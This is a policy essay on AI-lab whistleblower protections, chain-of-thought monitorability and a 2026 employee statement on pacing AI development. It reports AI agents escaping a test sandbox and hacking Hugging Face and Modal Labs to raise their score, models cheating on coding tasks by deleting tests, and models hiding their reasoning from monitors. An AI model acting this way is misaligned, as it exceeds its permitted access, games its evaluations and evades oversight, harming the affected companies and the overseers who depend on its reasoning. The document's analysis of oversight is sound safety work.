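| **Google DeepMind** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

No one who still worked at OpenAI signed the June letter by name. More than 700 employees had signed the letter demanding Altman's return seven months earlier, when Microsoft was offering them jobs. The only current employee of any company to sign the June letter by name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had previously worked at Anthropic. Two former OpenAI employees also stayed anonymous, although the company had promised less than two weeks earlier not to enforce the ban on criticism. They may have doubted the promise or had other reasons, such as wanting to work in the industry again.

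The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the same three bodies or the public, provided they protect trade secrets.
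4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories wanted promises from the companies because the law offered them little protection. Whistleblower statutes mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and no law yet covered many of the risks that worried the signatories. A researcher who thinks a model could escape its operators' control, unlike an accountant who reports fraud, may be unable to name a statute her employer has broken. As Sayidali and colleagues explain, the United States has no single whistleblower law. One federal act protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger", but only if they work for the government.

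### How the companies responded

OpenAI had already accepted much of the first principle in its May memo. According to The Decoder, around the time of the letter it also had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a new Safety and Security Committee that included Altman, the chief executive. Neither satisfies the second principle, which requires a way to raise concerns with regulators and an independent organisation as well as with the company. Staff with complaints about Altman would also have had reason to doubt a committee he sat on. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* described the committee as an attempt to meet safety concerns on the company's own terms.

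Anthropic moved towards the first principle in October 2024, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. It promised not to impose non-disparagement terms that would discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. The fourth principle would require much more of a company, which would have to tolerate an employee publishing its confidential information if they judged that nothing else had worked.

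California has since made part of the second principle compulsory. SB 53, a law on frontier models adopted in September 2025 (text at FindLaw), requires large developers to give certain staff an anonymous way to report catastrophic dangers internally. The developer must send the person who reported a monthly update and tell its officers and directors about the reports every quarter, leaving out anyone a report accuses. These rules do not create a route to an independent organisation.

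### An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law

During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues ask whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw the risk and told the government. Suppose an evaluator at an American lab thinks the test environment for a new model is too weak to contain it. Her managers disagree, and no law forbids the test.

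Four sets of rules could matter to someone in her position. SB 53 and New York's general whistleblower law are in force. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* is still a bill. The European Union's AI Act applies the EU whistleblower directive to breaches of the act.

| | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, colleagues with power to investigate | Lawsuit, court orders, legal fees |
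| **New York, general law** | Employees and contractors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to the public | Supervisors and public bodies | Reinstatement, back pay, legal fees |
| **Federal bill** | Current and former employees and contractors | A breach of federal law, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |
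| **EU directive** | Workers, contractors and former staff, with some cover for relatives | A breach of EU law, including the AI Act | Employer, public authorities and, in limited cases, the public | Set by each member state |

California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a breach of law, including a breach of SB 53. Someone who reports a danger that breaks no law is protected only if she is a "covered employee", meaning she is responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear how many staff this includes. (The institute's research director, Cullen O'Keefe, was among those who left OpenAI in 2024.) A safety evaluator probably qualifies if she is an employee and probably does not if she is a contractor, though labs often use contractors for safety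 testing. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

She must also have reasonable cause to believe that the danger arises from a "catastrophic risk". Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2026) defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

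The escape in July was the kind of event this definition covers. But a break-in at one company would probably cause far less than $1 billion in damage, so the evaluator would need good reason to expect something much worse. If she feared that criminals would direct the model to attack hospitals, the definition would not protect her, however many patients might die, because a person would be in charge of the attack. The institute points out that New York's law, by contrast, covers significant harm to even one person.

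SB 53 gives her another route if the lab counts as a large developer, meaning it has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. Such a lab must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. If the framework promises secure test environments and her managers have ignored that promise, they have broken the law, and any employee may report them. A safety norm that the lab announced voluntarily thus becomes enforceable, though a lab can limit its exposure by promising less. It can also be hard to know which labs the law covers. In January 2026, the institute could identify only OpenAI as a large developer from public information.

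If the evaluator reports the danger and the lab dismisses her, she must first show in court that her report was probably a contributing factor. The lab then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. This shift in the burden of proof matters because managers can nearly always give another reason. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53 might not have helped her, since child safety is not among the catastrophic risks it covers.

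A California court can also grant a temporary order while the case continues, and it must first consider whether the lab's conduct would frighten other staff into silence. The official fine is a much weaker deterrent because it is at most $10,000, about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. Other breaches of SB 53 can bring fines of up to $1 million. A lawsuit is therefore the more serious threat to the lab, but the employee has to bring it.

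An employee may use the anonymous internal channel if she believes in good faith that the danger exists, but she is protected against retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief, which is a stricter test. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could use the channel correctly, have her identity leak, and have no claim under the section. The institute adds that companies may be able to work out who made a report, especially if only a few people have access to the channel, and that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid them to try.

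If the evaluator worked in New York, the state's general whistleblower law would protect her, even as a contractor, for reporting a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The danger would not have to be catastrophic. The state's frontier-model law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, as WXXI News reported in October, and will impose further duties on developers. Because the general law also protects people who report breaches of law, it will cover employees who report breaches of those duties.

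In the EU, a lab with a dangerously weak test environment might itself have broken the law, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these developers, runs an anonymous reporting channel. The directive also allows people to go public in some cases, such as when they reasonably believe that a breach poses an imminent danger to the public. Its protection for relatives would be useful in the Bay Area, where couples often both work in AI. However, most frontier-lab researchers work there or in London, outside the EU.

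### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties. The bill would extend protection against retaliation to AI evaluators anywhere in the United States, including contractors and former employees. If the Labor Department did not decide an evaluator's complaint within 180 days, she could take it to federal court and request a jury trial. Her employer could not use an arbitration agreement to keep the dispute out of court.

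Sayidali and colleagues praise the bill because it protects disclosures about a substantial and specific danger even when nobody has broken the law. Its wording is slightly narrower, since it allows an employee to report a "failure to appropriately respond" to such a danger. The evaluator should qualify, because she has told her managers and they have decided to go ahead. Someone who went straight to a regulator before her managers knew of the problem might have a harder case, unless she reasonably believed they had already failed to deal with it.

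The bill would also have partly helped Kokotajlo. It forbids retaliation in the terms of "post-employment", which would plausibly include cancelling a former employee's equity because he had gone to Congress, and no contract could waive that protection. But it protects only reports made to officials or within the company, so a promise never to criticise OpenAI in public could probably still have been binding.

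Congress had not passed the bill by early November 2026. Grassley had tried in late September to pass it in the Senate by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, he and the Democrat Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on 17 November that Congress had yet to negotiate the final defence bill. If the whistleblower provisions do not pass before the new Congress meets in January, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

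As introduced in July, another federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal ones, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. If that happened, employees could lose the right to report breaches of SB 53 unless the federal law gave them an equivalent right. One sponsor has since been reworking the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

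### Telling officials and telling the public

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill expressly protects an employee who takes her warning to a journalist or posts it online. She would have to rely on her contract, her employer's goodwill or, if she acts with colleagues, perhaps labour law. US law therefore still does little to enforce the fourth principle of the 2024 letter.

This limits how much these laws can help researchers enforce norms themselves. Researchers at rival labs would not see a confidential report to California's Attorney General, so they could not respond to the broken norm by refusing the lab's job offers or criticising it. The laws are better suited to enforcement by the state, but the state may also be unable to act. The institute notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a lab has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction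 over such risks. In the example, the lab could still run the test the day after the evaluator made a fully protected report.

California's Attorney General must begin publishing annual summaries of whistleblower reports by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. A summary could show that concerns are increasing, but it would come too late to affect a particular release, and researchers could respond only if it identified the lab.

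### The case for confidentiality

Labs have legitimate reasons to keep some things secret. A description of a new training method could save a rival months of work. An account of how a lab protects its model weights could help someone steal them, and proof that a model can help make a pathogen may contain part of the instructions. People who worry about AI risk have as much reason as the labs to want such details kept private. Szilard similarly wanted physicists to withhold results on fission.

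Ordinary confidentiality terms already protect a company's secrets, so the need for secrecy does not justify a non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI's exit agreement also banned criticism that revealed no secrets. Leike's complaint that his team lacked computing power, for example, gave rivals nothing they could copy. A ban on criticism mainly protects the company's reputation, and researchers' disapproval works as a sanction partly because it is expected to damage that reputation.

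The argument is stronger against publishing confidential information, and the signatories of the 2024 letter accepted part of it. They agreed that staff should protect trade secrets and avoid releasing confidential details unnecessarily. They also agreed that once an adequate anonymous process exists, people should use it before going public. Until then, they wanted to remain free to tell the public.

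The letter does not say who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. If each employee decides alone, a lab with many careful employees may still suffer a harmful leak. Suppose 200 people know a dangerous detail, and each has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that publication is justified. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 per cent. The figure is only an illustration, since real colleagues discuss such things and influence one another. Still, it shows why even a person who trusts her own judgement might accept a rule that she must take dangerous details to someone else first.

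The fourth principle means little if the company decides whether its own process has failed, because managers who have dismissed a warning are unlikely to agree that it has. An outside body that could read confidential material and had the power to act would be a better judge. The evaluator could show it exactly how a model might escape without revealing the weakness to anyone who would exploit it. Security is even a reason to allow such reports, which is presumably why the federal bill protects people who tell officials about lapses that could let outsiders steal advanced AI technology.

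Without a body of that kind, employees have to give the warning without the details. "The lab ran the test without the safeguards it had promised" tells other researchers something useful without helping an attacker much. But the lab can deny it, and the evidence that would settle the matter may be what the employee should not publish. Labs can also guard against leaks by telling fewer staff about dangerous results, which would leave fewer people able to warn anyone. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 reopened the argument over how much secrecy a lab may demand.

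## The norm of keeping AI reasoning readable

Two of those three researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, were the lead authors of a 2025 paper in which people from rival labs wrote a safety norm together. They wanted developers to preserve monitorability, the extent to which people can follow what an AI system is doing by reading its written reasoning. This is the AI case closest to Haas's model, because the group started from a shared technical account of a problem rather than a dispute with an employer.

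### Why models write out their reasoning

Before answering a hard question, a reasoning model writes out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought, and uses it to reach the answer. A model fixing faulty software might write down a guess about the cause, try a fix, and note that deleting the failed test would also make the error disappear. Anyone who reads that note can step in before the model deletes the test. Labs usually leave the reading to a second AI system, called a monitor, because there is far too much text for people to read.

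Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which pass each piece of text through a fixed number of layers. That number limits how many steps in a row a model can take before it produces more text. For a longer calculation, it has to write down an intermediate result and read it back in, much as most people need paper for long division, so the writing is part of the calculation on hard tasks.

In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues showed in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that a monitor was far better at catching an OpenAI model cheating on coding tasks when it could read the model's reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions and answers. The monitor worked even though it was weaker than the model it was checking.

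Developers can make a model's written reasoning less informative without meaning to. Training that rewards only correct answers does not push the reasoning to look good, but if training also rewards reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning and behave as before. Some newer designs also let a model do more of its calculation internally, as numbers that people cannot read.

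### The 2025 position paper

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) described readable reasoning as a valuable opportunity for safety that developers could easily lose. The paper has 41 authors.

| Affiliation | Authors |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 11 |
| OpenAI | 6 |
| UK AI Security Institute (a government body) | 6 |
| Anthropic | 5 |
| Meta, Amazon, Scale AI and Magic | 4 |
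| Other research organisations and universities | 9 |

More than half of the researchers who wrote the paper worked at the three best-known frontier labs, but none listed xAI or a Chinese developer as an affiliation. They wrote as individuals, so the paper did not commit any company to anything, though some of them, such as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, had considerable influence over how their employers built models. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever were among the paper's four outside endorsers.

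The authors argued that the most serious harms, such as a model sabotaging its developer's work, would probably take planning, and that a model would have to do much of that planning in writing. Models also tend to write out their reasoning when they don't need to, which gives monitors a further chance to notice trouble. The authors asked developers to do three things:

1. develop tests of monitorability, and work with other researchers towards standard ones;
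2. publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models;
3. take the results into account when deciding whether to train or release a model.

The paper's requests are mild. A lab whose model becomes harder to read during training "might prefer" an earlier version, and it might also accept a small loss of monitorability in return for a large gain in safety. The paper proposed no minimum level of monitorability and no ban on any design. It also did not recommend showing the reasoning to users, because a lab that feared embarrassment would be tempted to train the text to look safe.

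They admitted that a model can do some harmful reasoning internally, so innocent-looking text is not strong evidence that the model is safe. Some dangerous acts need little reasoning, and future models may learn to conceal what they are doing. A firm promise to keep reasoning exactly as it is could also rule out training methods that would make models safer.

The authors meet most of Haas's criteria for an epistemic community. They agree that people should be able to oversee powerful AI systems, and their recommendations amount to a common policy. Their causal beliefs are narrower than those that divided the experts McLean interviewed. Someone who puts the chance of an AI takeover at 1 per cent can still accept that hard tasks require written reasoning and that some kinds of training make it less informative.

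They were weakest on tests of validity, since existing tests did not separate models that have to write out their reasoning from models that merely tend to, and the authors could not say how much monitorability was enough. But they did say that developers should publish results "unless and until such evaluations demonstrably lack safety value". This condition for giving up is close to Haas's test of whether experts withdraw when the evidence contradicts them, and few warnings about AI include one.

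### Whether the writing reflects the computation

A common objection is that a model's written reasoning may not be its real reasoning. Korbak and colleagues cite experiments in which models' explanations left out something that influenced their answers. A monitor could therefore read a plausible explanation and miss part of the real reasoning.

The authors replied that a chain of thought can be incomplete and still be useful as one safeguard among several. In a November 2025 talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, one of the lead authors added that researchers had concentrated on tasks easy enough for a model to solve without writing anything down. He said that the written reasoning on those tasks may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but that it is often quite faithful on very difficult tasks.

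Later evidence weakens this reply. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports monitoring failures on tasks the models could not do without written reasoning. The experiments covered only harmless behaviour and models far smaller than the leading ones, so the results may not apply to frontier labs' models. The position paper had already acknowledged that, even on a hard task, a model might write down only the innocent part of its reasoning.

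The best practical evidence for keeping AI reasoning readable comes from the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety organisation that took part in the outside investigation, said the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought to work out what had happened. The text may have been incomplete, but without it they would have understood much less.

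### What the labs have done

OpenAI acted on the first recommendation within five months by releasing a set of tests with *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). In the underlying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues warned that different training methods, different data or even continued growth in scale might reduce monitorability. Google DeepMind researchers defined opaque serial depth, roughly the longest run of calculation a model can do without writing anything readable. By the time of the November talk, system cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all discussed the subject. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took it up in January with *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026).

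The labs have not agreed on a standard test. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposed easy-to-run measures of how easily a reader can follow the text and how much of the reasoning it covers. More than a year later, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) set out what developers should disclose but let each choose how to measure it. This lets methods improve but makes results hard to compare between labs.

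OpenAI also tries to hide the chain of thought from the automated graders that score a model's answers in training, so that training doesn't reward the model for making its reasoning look good. This is getting harder because, as Pachocki (2026) explained in *An Alien Mind*, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages.

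Labs can break this rule by accident. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists reasoning that leaks into the grading as one way developers could lose monitorability. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post, Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that it had accidentally put training pressure on its models' reasoning. Rivals could hardly have discovered this without the disclosure.

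### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to write down incriminating information and better at controlling what it wrote. In tests on chains of thought of roughly 1,000 tokens (pieces of words), it controlled its reasoning 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol. When testers told it to avoid detection, it sometimes did, but OpenAI found no evidence that it could do so on tasks that require long reasoning.

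OpenAI nevertheless called Astra better aligned. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that some of the evidence for Astra's good behaviour comes from reading its reasoning. The criticism is fair, because fewer flags are weaker evidence of good behaviour when a monitor has less information. But the monitors OpenAI uses in practice also see a model's actions, and Korbak, who still worked at the company then, said they remained reliable.

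OpenAI published the decline, as the 2025 paper had recommended. It is less clear how much the result influenced the decision to release the model. Korbak found that Astra's control over its reasoning had grown during training, so an earlier version might have been easier to monitor, though probably less capable. The paper had suggested going back to an earlier version in this situation. OpenAI did not break the norm by releasing the later one, because labs were only expected to consider going back.

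The cause of the decline matters more for the norm's future. Korbak attributed it to a jump in intelligence, not to a change of design or direct pressure on the reasoning. Pachocki likewise wrote that models were getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at managing without it. According to the LessWrong post, the drop is too large for greater ability alone to explain. If OpenAI is right, a lab could follow all three recommendations and still lose monitorability by building a more capable model. Labs would then have to limit capability, at least until they had another way to check their models.

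### Recurrent depth and the reaction to it

Days before the release, The Information reported that Astra used a technique called recurrent depth. The model feeds text through the same block of layers several times, producing no text between rounds (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*). The 2025 paper had cited research on this technique as a threat to monitorability.

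Researchers objected within hours. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Pachocki replied that evening that the depth of calculation in OpenAI's current models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Some critics then softened their views. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said a doubling did not worry him much, but a slide towards many more rounds did.

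Some evidence supports Nanda's view that the amount matters. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested two small models with four, six and eight rounds. Under ordinary conditions, the larger model's average score hardly changed (74.7 per cent with four rounds and 74.8 with eight). When the testers asked the models to conceal their reasoning, scores on logic, science and engineering questions fell as the rounds increased. Models this small are a poor guide to Astra, and a future model may use far more than eight rounds.

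Adler's red line was stricter than anything in the 2025 paper, which recommended only that a lab think before adopting such a design and explain its decision. In a little over a year, some researchers were treating that recommendation as a prohibition. A prohibition is easier to enforce, but people can also use it to punish a lab that never accepted it.

### Who could detect a breach, and what it would cost

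Outsiders learned about Astra's design from a leak, and many at first thought it was worse than it was. This mistake could have destroyed the norm, because rivals who thought OpenAI had abandoned readable reasoning would have had less reason to keep it themselves. Pachocki said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting".

The UK AI Security Institute, a government tester, had more access, but not enough to complete its tests of how well Astra can be monitored when acting as an agent. It found Astra much better than earlier GPT models at solving mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning, but warned that the model might have seen some of the problems in training.

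Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests a more dependable method. Labs would report the opaque serial depth of their strongest models, including unreleased prototypes, and an outside body would verify the figures. To protect trade secrets, the verifier could interview employees instead of inspecting the design. The interviews, along with a way for employees to report false figures, would make lying risky. Labs would also publish their policy on less readable designs so that researchers could hold them to it.

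Companies that signed the White House's voluntary September 2026 accord on safety controls have promised to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. If their contracts let them examine a model's design, these auditors could check whether its reasoning stays readable.

Even a lab that expects to be caught may find the norm too expensive to follow. Some studies that Kahn describes found that looped designs match ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. If that held at full scale, a lab that spends $10 billion a year on running its models would give up savings of at least $5 billion a year by avoiding looped designs. In the earlier game, the researchers' sanction of 1.6 would no longer deter a lab if a cheaper design raised the gain from racing to 2.

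Labs also benefit from readable reasoning themselves, because it helps them find out why a model misbehaved. Micah Carroll, a researcher at OpenAI, expects monitorability to become a bottleneck for responsible developers and thinks shared limits would be in everyone's interest. He is probably right about labs that fear an accident more than falling behind, but a lab under severe commercial pressure may decide differently.

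### The search for a common limit

In Astra's system card, OpenAI promised not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models were aligned, but it did not say what the limit was.

Balesni had been trying to get several companies to make a firmer commitment. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three dismissed researchers, write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that he did this in discussion with OpenAI's executives and board members, and that The Information's article damaged the effort. They now want frontier labs to make no further changes that reduce monitorability for as long as safety depends on it. Financial Express reported in October that OpenAI stood by the dismissals but agreed that preserving monitorability requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI.

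Researchers disagree about what a commitment to readable reasoning should forbid. One option, debated in *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, is to let a lab use any design as long as it can still monitor the model well enough. ("Neuralese" is a nickname for internal reasoning that people cannot read.) This leaves room for better methods, but the lab finds out whether it has complied only after paying for the training, when staff will find it hard to argue for shelving the model. A ban on particular designs would apply earlier and be easier to check, but it might outlaw a harmless design, and it would do nothing if models became harder to monitor because they were more capable.

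Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doubts that labs should coordinate around readable reasoning. He considers it too fragile to support long-term safety and fears people will take lasting reassurance from it. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation answered that a useful method is worth keeping until there is a replacement. Both could be right if any commitment has an end date or a condition for replacing it. The 2025 paper had warned against unconditional promises for a similar reason.

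In late November Pachocki proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* reports that the limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. This would cap a model's capability whatever its design, which makes sense if capability is what erodes monitorability, but it also looks more like the joint limit on output that worries antitrust lawyers. The White House accord provides for regular meetings on safety standards, and Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* suggests that these might serve as the antitrust waiver Amodei wanted. Altman endorsed the proposal, but Pachocki did not specify an initial limit or a starting date.

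## The Pacing the Frontier statement of July 2026

Four months before Pachocki called for common limits, he and more than 1,100 other employees of rival AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help make such limits possible. The statement had more signatories, from more companies, than the joint letter on military AI by Google and OpenAI staff. But OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, so it is weak evidence that staff can restrain a company that wants to go faster.

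### The attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model found a previously unknown vulnerability that let them reach the internet, then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's production systems. Axios reports that they also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, to try to score higher on the test. Hugging Face had contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own models.

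*Pacing the Frontier* appeared a week later, on 28 July. It is about AI that automates AI research, which Anthropic had warned about in June, and does not mention the attack. Some signatories mentioned the attack in their comments, and Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, called it "a clear and undeniable warning sign". The attack probably helps explain why so many people signed, but it explains less about what they asked for.

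### What the signatories asked for

The statement is only a few sentences long. The table paraphrases Pacing the Frontier (2026) and notes what each part leaves open.

| Claim or request | Left open |
|---|---|
| Leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research | Whether the signatories agree |
| AI's abilities may grow faster than people can understand or control | How likely this is, and what harm would follow |
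| Society may need the option to buy time | Whether it needs more time now, and who would decide |
| Competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone | What a company should do in the meantime |
| The world lacks the tools to pace the whole frontier | What the tools would be |
| The US government should support an international effort to develop them | Which countries would take part, and by when |

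Pacing means deliberately controlling the speed of development across all leading developers at once. The signatories wanted the ability to do this but were not yet asking anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of those he had spoken to "don't want a pause", only the option of one. Some journalists missed the distinction. ABC13 Houston's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story, reported that staff had urged the government to slow development.

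The signatories asked the government to act and requested nothing of their employers. They described competition in terms much like the prisoner's dilemma, and they hoped an outside authority would change the incentives, as governments did for producers of CFCs. Ullas Gargi, an engineer at Meta, called the ozone treaty "an inspiring model". But research inside private companies is harder to measure than CFC production, which is presumably why the signatories wanted technical tools as well as rules.

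### Who signed

The statement had 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 anonymous, when the GitHub user akrolsmir copied the list on launch day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). By 2 August it had 1,324 (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

The last column of the table uses figures from Andrew Trask, who counted signatories again that evening and divided the counts by staff numbers from LinkedIn. His figures appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

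| Employer | Signatories at launch | Share of the list | Share of the employer's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | – |
| Others | 18 | 2% | – |

Trask's percentages are much lower than the 97 per cent of OpenAI staff who demanded Altman's return in 2023. His figures probably understate support among researchers, because he divided by the total number of employees. On the other hand, the statement's signatories also include recruiters, account executives and a content producer.

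Senior people signed at a much higher rate. They included Amodei and four other co-founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Ilya Sutskever had also signed by August. Other signatories were Korbak, Balesni and Wang, whom OpenAI dismissed in October, and Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic soon after signing. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously absent.

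### Whether staff were constraining their employers

Staff constrain a company when they make it do something it would rather not do, but Anthropic and OpenAI showed no reluctance here. Amodei signed, and both companies endorsed the statement publicly. The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reports that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, also supported the initiative. According to Axios, Altman told reporters on 29 July that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, so the company had a chance to argue for language it could accept.

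The main idea also came from a company. Nolan reports that Anthropic argued in June that the world lacked tools to pace AI development deliberately, a claim the signatories repeated almost word for word. Earlier in July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a standards body to test new models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026).

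Meta is the exception. On the day the statement appeared, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' discussion of AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and said that tight control would mean "abandoning our values", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Meta's 62 signatures may be better evidence of conviction than Anthropic's 533, because Meta employees risked annoying their chief executive by signing, while Anthropic employees were agreeing with theirs. The Meta signatures still put little pressure on Zuckerberg, because nobody threatened to resign or refuse work.

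### What the cautious wording achieved

Mowshowitz thinks the drafters went about as far as they could without losing signatures. He credits them with asking for preparation instead of immediate action, choosing "pace" over "pause", and not mentioning the worst dangers. Someone could sign without believing that AI might kill everyone or that a slowdown was already necessary.

The signatories' comments support him. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought an attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. At OpenAI, Joshua Achiam hoped the tools would not be "expansive or excessive", while Micah Carroll wrote that the world might soon need an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Sofia Liguori, the DeepMind organiser, signed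 although she was wary of talk about "rogue" models.

The same breadth made the statement easy for companies to endorse. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected: "It is their company. They could just stop." This is unfair to ordinary employees, who cannot stop anything, and it ignores what a lab would lose by stopping alone. But it exposes a weakness in the endorsements. Endorsing required no sacrifice and put off the hard decision, so even a lab that never intended to slow down would endorse the statement, and its rivals could not distinguish it from a lab that sincerely wanted joint restraint.

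John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, signed partly to "establish common knowledge" that coordination might become necessary. He also wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms for it voluntarily, before the government became involved. That work would have been a better test of the companies' sincerity, because it would have taken staff time and might have required them to reveal how they operate.

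### Objections from outside and from signatories

The economist Christian Catalini asked, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" Several signatories shared his concern. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and thought that any slowdown should be international and enforceable. Catalini's concern is a strong argument against American labs slowing down alone. It is a weaker argument against developing the tools, since an agreement with China could not be enforced without a way to verify it. If the tools worked and China still refused, the United States would again have to decide whether to slow down alone.

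Supporters of open-weight models had published their own letter four days earlier. According to Willison, Microsoft led the effort, and 235 companies signed, including Nvidia, Amazon and later OpenAI. They argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that openness lets outsiders find weaknesses and develop safeguards. A pacing scheme could conflict with their position because it would be hard to apply to models that anyone can download and alter, and because rules written around the largest labs might protect them from smaller competitors. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, who signed the pacing statement, shared part of this worry. He wrote that many proposals for a slowdown concentrate power, and that a mechanism invented in a crisis would be a bad one.

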